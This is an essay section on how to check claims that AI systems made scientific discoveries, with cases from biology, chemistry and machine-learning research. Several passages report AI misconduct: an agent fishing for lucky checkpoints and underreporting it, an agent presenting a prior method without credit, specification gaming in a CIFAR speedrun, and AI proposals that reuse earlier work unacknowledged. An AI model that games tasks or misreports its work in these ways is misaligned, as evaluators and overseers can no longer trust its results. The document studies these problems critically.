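A laboratory that wants to keep its logs private could still publish an encrypted copy with each announcement, as First Proof did with its answers in February. If a dispute arose, the laboratory could give a referee the key. The referee could then be sure that nobody had edited the file since the announcement, but not that it was complete.

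### What outsiders can still check

Outsiders don't need these records to compare a proof with the literature and add missing references. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, invite students, professors and enthusiasts to do this for OpenAI's October manuscripts, which they say can be hard to understand and have incomplete citations. They are recruiting reviewers by subject, which should help because people who work in an area are the most likely to recognise an old lemma from it.

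If the model is public, anyone can give it the problem again with web search turned off. AGMAI would like companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. Repeated runs can show whether the model can find the proof without searching, whether it keeps using the same argument and whether it names a source, but not which pages the system opened in the original run.

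## Claims of discovery outside mathematics

Mathematicians can compare an AI proof with earlier proofs step by step, even if they never see a log of the run. Comparison with earlier work is much harder when an AI system proposes a biological mechanism, a compound or a way to train models. Such ideas can overlap with earlier ones to varying degrees, and whether one is new depends on how narrowly it is stated. For example, the claim that a drug reduces scarring in human liver tissue may be new even if earlier work had claimed that its class of drugs reduces scarring.

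An experiment can show that a drug reduces scarring, for example, but not whether the AI system that proposed it worked out the idea, found it in a paper or guessed. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), a framework for matching scientific claims to evidence, warns that people can mistake a hypothesis that is ready to test for a broader discovery.

### A hypothesis about stolen tails

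In early 2025, Google announced its AI co-scientist, a system in which several Gemini agents propose hypotheses, search the literature, criticise the proposals and rank them in a tournament. José Penadés of Imperial College London and his colleagues tried the system on a question they had answered in work not yet published.

The question concerns bacteriophages (phages), viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a shell called a capsid, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to particular bacteria and injects the DNA. Some pieces of bacterial DNA spread by travelling inside phage particles. One family, the capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs), makes its own capsids. Identical cf-PICIs occur in several bacterial species, which puzzled the team because a phage can usually infect only a narrow range of bacteria. The team eventually discovered that the capsids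 leave the cell without tails and then attach to tails from various phages.

The team asked the co-scientist how cf-PICIs could spread across species. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, which they wrote with Google researchers, reports that the co-scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched their mechanism. According to New Scientist's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?* (2025), Penadés was so shocked that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer.

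A leak seems unlikely, because a pending patent had kept the study out of print, according to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025). But accounts of what the system received differ. Horizons lists the research question, the team's introduction and its references, while New Scientist says the material included a paper the team had published in 2023. Google's account in Nature, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, calls the input "only minimal background information". These descriptions are compatible, but I wouldn't call an introduction minimal, because it usually sets out the facts that make an answer plausible.

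The title of Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues' 2023 paper, *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails*, already contains much of the hypothesis. The team studied an element from *E. coli* that has genes for a capsid and for packaging DNA, but none for a tail. Two phages could mobilise it. Under the electron microscope, the researchers saw the phage's own capsids, about 60 nanometres wide, and smaller ones of about 46 nanometres attached to phage tails. Disabling the element's packaging genes one at a time stopped or severely reduced its transfer but didn't affect the phage. Schmidt, Faith and Secor (2023) repeated the conclusion that these elements make capsids and steal tails in *PICI thieves*, a commentary in the same issue.

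From there the hypothesis takes a short chain of reasoning:

1. A cf-PICI makes its own capsid, so the only part it takes from a phage is the tail.
2. The tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter.
3. Identical cf-PICIs occur in several species, and one kind of phage usually can't infect them all.
4. So cf-PICI capsids probably work with tails from different kinds of phage.

The first step comes from the 2023 paper, the second is textbook biology, the third is the puzzle the team put to the system, and the fourth is the top-ranked hypothesis. According to New Scientist, the researchers had missed this hypothesis because they thought a cf-PICI could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. Those phages can already infect that cell's species, so their tails wouldn't explain a jump to another species. The magazine suggests the co-scientist may have got the right answer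 by overlooking this apparent limitation. The human team also had to show by experiment that capsids pick up tails outside the cell.

According to Google's Nature paper, the system worked "independently" and took two days. Dolan (2025), in *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, contrasts this with more than a decade of human work. But that decade includes the discovery that cf-PICIs make their own capsids, which the system could read in the 2023 paper. A fairer comparison would count only the work done after that paper.

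Penadés, who has received no funding from Google, told New Scientist that "everything was already published, but in different bits" and that the system put it together. He still thinks the tool will be "game-changing". Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* also presents AI as a way to accelerate human insight, though the researchers are now developing the platform with Google. Maria Liakata, who studies language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons she wasn't surprised that an AI could combine existing information into new knowledge, and described the Google study as "more of a showcase paper".

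Penadés's description seems right, and it makes the hypothesis a recombination, like Swanson's inference about fish oil. But Swanson had to connect two separate bodies of papers, while nearly everything in this hypothesis came from one team's paper and the question.

None of the other AI systems the team tried found the answer, which suggests that the inference wasn't trivial. However, Penadés says some of them failed even when given the paper describing the answer, so their failures are weak evidence that the answer was hard to work out.

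The team also assessed the rest of the co-scientist's top five hypotheses and says that some opened new lines of research. A confirmed result from one of those would be better evidence of discovery, because the researchers did not already have an answer for the system to match.

Edison Scientific, a company in San Francisco, reports that its research system, Kosmos, has both reproduced earlier findings and made new ones. *Kosmos* (2025) highlights seven discoveries in fields from neuroscience to materials science. Three reproduce findings from preprints or unpublished manuscripts that the system didn't open during the run, and the company presents the other four as new. The preprints could still have been in the underlying model's training data. Independent scientists judged 79.4% of the statements in Kosmos reports accurate, but this figure doesn't measure whether the findings were new.

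### Were the liver drugs already known?

Gary Peltz of Stanford gave the co-scientist a single prompt about liver fibrosis, progressive scarring of the liver. He asked it to look at epigenomic mechanisms, chemical changes that affect gene activity without changing the DNA sequence. It proposed drugs against three targets: enzymes called histone deacetylases (HDACs) and the proteins DNMT1 and BRD4.

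Peltz's team tested the proposals on organoids, small clusters of human liver cells grown in the laboratory. Drugs against HDACs and BRD4 strongly reduced fibrosis, but those against DNMT1 didn't. Vorinostat, one of the HDAC drugs and an approved cancer treatment, also seemed to promote the growth of healthy liver cells.

Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics told New Scientist that all the drugs were "well established to be antifibrotic" and that there was "nothing new here". Peltz was more impressed. Dolan reports that Peltz found over 180,000 papers on liver fibrosis in the medical database PubMed, but only seven that also mentioned vorinostat. Four of these turned out to be unrelated to fibrosis, and another only listed the drug in a data table. The remaining two studied vorinostat as a treatment for liver fibrosis.

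Peltz's own count supports O'Reilly's point that the idea was already on record, because one earlier study would have been enough. It also shows that the idea was obscure, so finding it was useful. The organoid results may be new, since testing a known idea in a better model of the human liver can produce new data. But a system that searches the literature could have found either of the two studies, so the system's success with vorinostat doesn't show that it reasoned its way to the idea.

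Peltz had also chosen two targets himself, which had more published support, but drugs against them failed. So two of the co-scientist's three choices worked, and neither of Peltz's did. If two of the five were going to work whoever had picked them, there are $\binom{5}{2} = 10$ possible pairs of successes, of which $\binom{3}{2} = 3$ include only the co-scientist's choices. A split this favourable to the system would therefore happen by chance 30% of the time.

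Disputes like this are likely to recur. Chemistry World's *Could AI research assistants speed up scientific discovery?* says that both the co-scientist and Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, could match approved drugs to unrelated diseases. In such cases the drug is already known, so only its use can be new. Google DeepMind announced in May 2026 that it was opening Co-Scientist to individual researchers, so there will be many more candidates to check.

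### Looking for the source instead of rating novelty

Reviewers who only rate an idea's novelty rely on what they happen to remember. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) instead asked 13 experts to look for existing work that resembled each of 50 AI-written research documents, such as proposals for new experiments on language models. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the earlier papers' authors to check the matches.

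The experts found that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) either paraphrased existing work, with a method that matched it step by step, or borrowed significantly from it. Most of the rest resembled earlier work to some degree, and only a small fraction seemed completely new. The documents didn't acknowledge the work they borrowed from.

The 24% is more likely to be too low than too high, because failing to find a prior source doesn't prove that the work is new. If the experts found 80% of the sources that existed, for example, the true share would be $0.24/0.8 = 30\%$. These documents date from February 2025 or earlier, so the share could be quite different for current models.

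Automatic plagiarism detectors did poorly. Gupta and Pruthi describe copied material that had already passed several layers of filtering and expert review. Tools that look for shared wording can miss a copied method if it is described in different words. Suppose an old paper describes asking a model a question in several languages and trusting the answer if most of the replies agree. A proposal for "cross-lingual consensus verification" could describe the same procedure without sharing any sentences with that paper. An expert who knows the old method would recognise the procedure.

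### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

Chemists can check whether a compound is new by measuring its structure and looking it up, but a dispute that began in 2023 shows how this check can go wrong. A team led by Gerbrand Ceder at Berkeley announced that its automated laboratory, the A-Lab, had synthesised 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Computer calculations picked the targets, algorithms trained on the literature proposed recipes, and robots carried them out. Software then identified the products by X-ray diffraction.

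The team described all the targets as new to the laboratory, meaning they weren't in the training data of the algorithms that proposed the recipes. That makes them new in something like Boden's psychological sense, but chemists could already have made them.

The main problem was disorder. In an ordered crystal, each element has its own positions, while in a disordered one, two elements can share the same positions at random. The difference shows up in X-ray diffraction. Planes of atoms a distance $d$ apart reflect X-rays of wavelength $\lambda$ strongly at an angle $\theta$ given by Bragg's law,

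$$\lambda = 2d\sin\theta.$$

If a crystal's layers are 3 ångströms apart and all alike on average, as in a disordered crystal, X-rays with a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms produce a first peak at $\theta \approx 14.9°$. If layers of two metals alternate, the pattern repeats only every 6 ångströms, which adds a peak at about 7.4°. The extra peak can be faint when the metals scatter X-rays similarly. Software that ignores the absence of the extra peak can therefore report a new ordered compound when the sample is a known disordered one.

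Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds of this kind. New Scientist reports that one of them, Robert Palgrave of University College London, went further and judged that none of the materials was new.

Ceder had already replied in December 2023 to an earlier version of Palgrave's criticism. Chemistry World reports that he posted further data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He conceded that a human could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. That is a fair defence of the automation, but it doesn't show that the compounds were new.

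Other materials researchers have been more explicit about the limits of their methods. *How the AI-assisted discovery and synthesis of a ternary oxide*, by the Toyota Research Institute and partners including a centre for electron microscopy, uses work on one compound to illustrate what the field still can't do well. Microscopy can help in such cases because it shows how atoms are arranged in a small region, whereas powder diffraction averages over the whole sample. More recent work on language models, described earlier, requires materials that entered a database after the model's cutoff. This guards against recall of the entry, but chemists may have made the compound years before it was entered.

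### A training method that two models had never seen

Machine learning allows a cleaner experiment, because researchers can ask a model for a published method that was not in its training data. The research group Epoch AI tried this in October 2026 (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave AI agents 3,000 hours of GPU time each, without internet access, to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline.

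The human result used for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from a paper posted in January 2026. In SDPO, a model attempts a task and receives feedback, such as an error message from a program it wrote. The same model then recomputes its predictions for that attempt with the feedback included, and training moves its original predictions towards the new ones. The feedback can therefore help the model correct particular words or symbols, whereas a pass or fail result doesn't show where the mistake was.

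Epoch scored each agent by the share of SDPO's improvement that it achieved,

$$\frac{\text{agent's score}-\text{baseline}}{\text{SDPO's score}-\text{baseline}}.$$

For instance, if the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, an agent that reached 51.5 would get 15%. Any method with the same improvement would have received the same score, so the agents didn't have to find SDPO itself.

| Model | Access to the SDPO paper | Result |
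|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | No improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably in training | Highest score, but below SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably in training | Better than the older models, but below SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5, second test | Full text supplied | Below SDPO |

Sol's gain fell from an initial 35% to 15% after Owen and Bye accounted for its method slowing training and excluded improvements outside the task's scope. Even the remaining 15% seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to.

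Both older models also repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that one would score well by chance. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of five runs will be about 1.2 points above the average. In the example above, those 1.2 points would look like 12% of SDPO's gain, even with no new method. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up.

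GPT-6 Astra's write-up, by contrast, didn't mention SDPO. Someone who read only the write-up and didn't know the SDPO paper could easily have taken the method for Astra's invention. But the record of the run shows that Astra searched the starting code for "SDPO" and derived its method from a partial reimplementation, which is unusually direct evidence that a model used a prior result without crediting it. Owen and Bye conclude that memory accounted for most of Astra's score.

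However, we can't attribute the whole difference between the older and newer models to the paper, because the newer models are also more capable in general and might have scored higher even without exposure to SDPO. The second test of Fable 5 is a better control because only the model's access to the paper changes.

That test also makes the low scores harder to interpret. Fable 5 still fell short when given the method, and Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. An agent could therefore have a good new idea and score badly because it couldn't make the idea work. Epoch has tested only one human method so far, and it picked one that had succeeded. Most human researchers given the same budget might not match it either.

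### Records and what they prove

Public speed contests provide another kind of evidence, because an AI system that beats every entry on the leaderboard under the same rules can't simply have copied one of them. Its solution may still use only familiar techniques. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) complain in *INNOGYM* that most benchmarks measure whether answers are correct and overlook how the methods differ.

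Entrants in one contest try to train NanoGPT, a small language model, to a set level in as few steps as possible. Prime Intellect, an AI company, started its agents from a baseline of 3,290 steps, when the human record was 2,600. In the company's earlier experiments, the agents had struggled to find new ideas, possibly because they paid too much attention to changes that people had already proposed. This time the company gave them no internet access. The best agents closed much of the 690-step gap, but every successful technique resembled something in the literature, so the models may have known it from training.

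People working on NanoGPT have produced larger advances. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives the example of Muon, a new way to update a model's parameters, which cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes in October 2024.

*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a 2026 test in which models tried to speed up the training of an image classifier on a single GPU. Claude Fable 5 reached a state-of-the-art result but also stood out for exploiting loopholes in the task, so someone had to read the code before counting an improvement as a discovery.

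In January 2026, a system called TTT-Discover, which continues to train its model while working on a problem, set a speed record for a GPU program used in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Its version improved on the best human ones by more than 15%. The engineers who had set the task called the result "legit", but they recognised the strategy as "similar to the current best humans, but executed better", mainly because it combined more operations into one.
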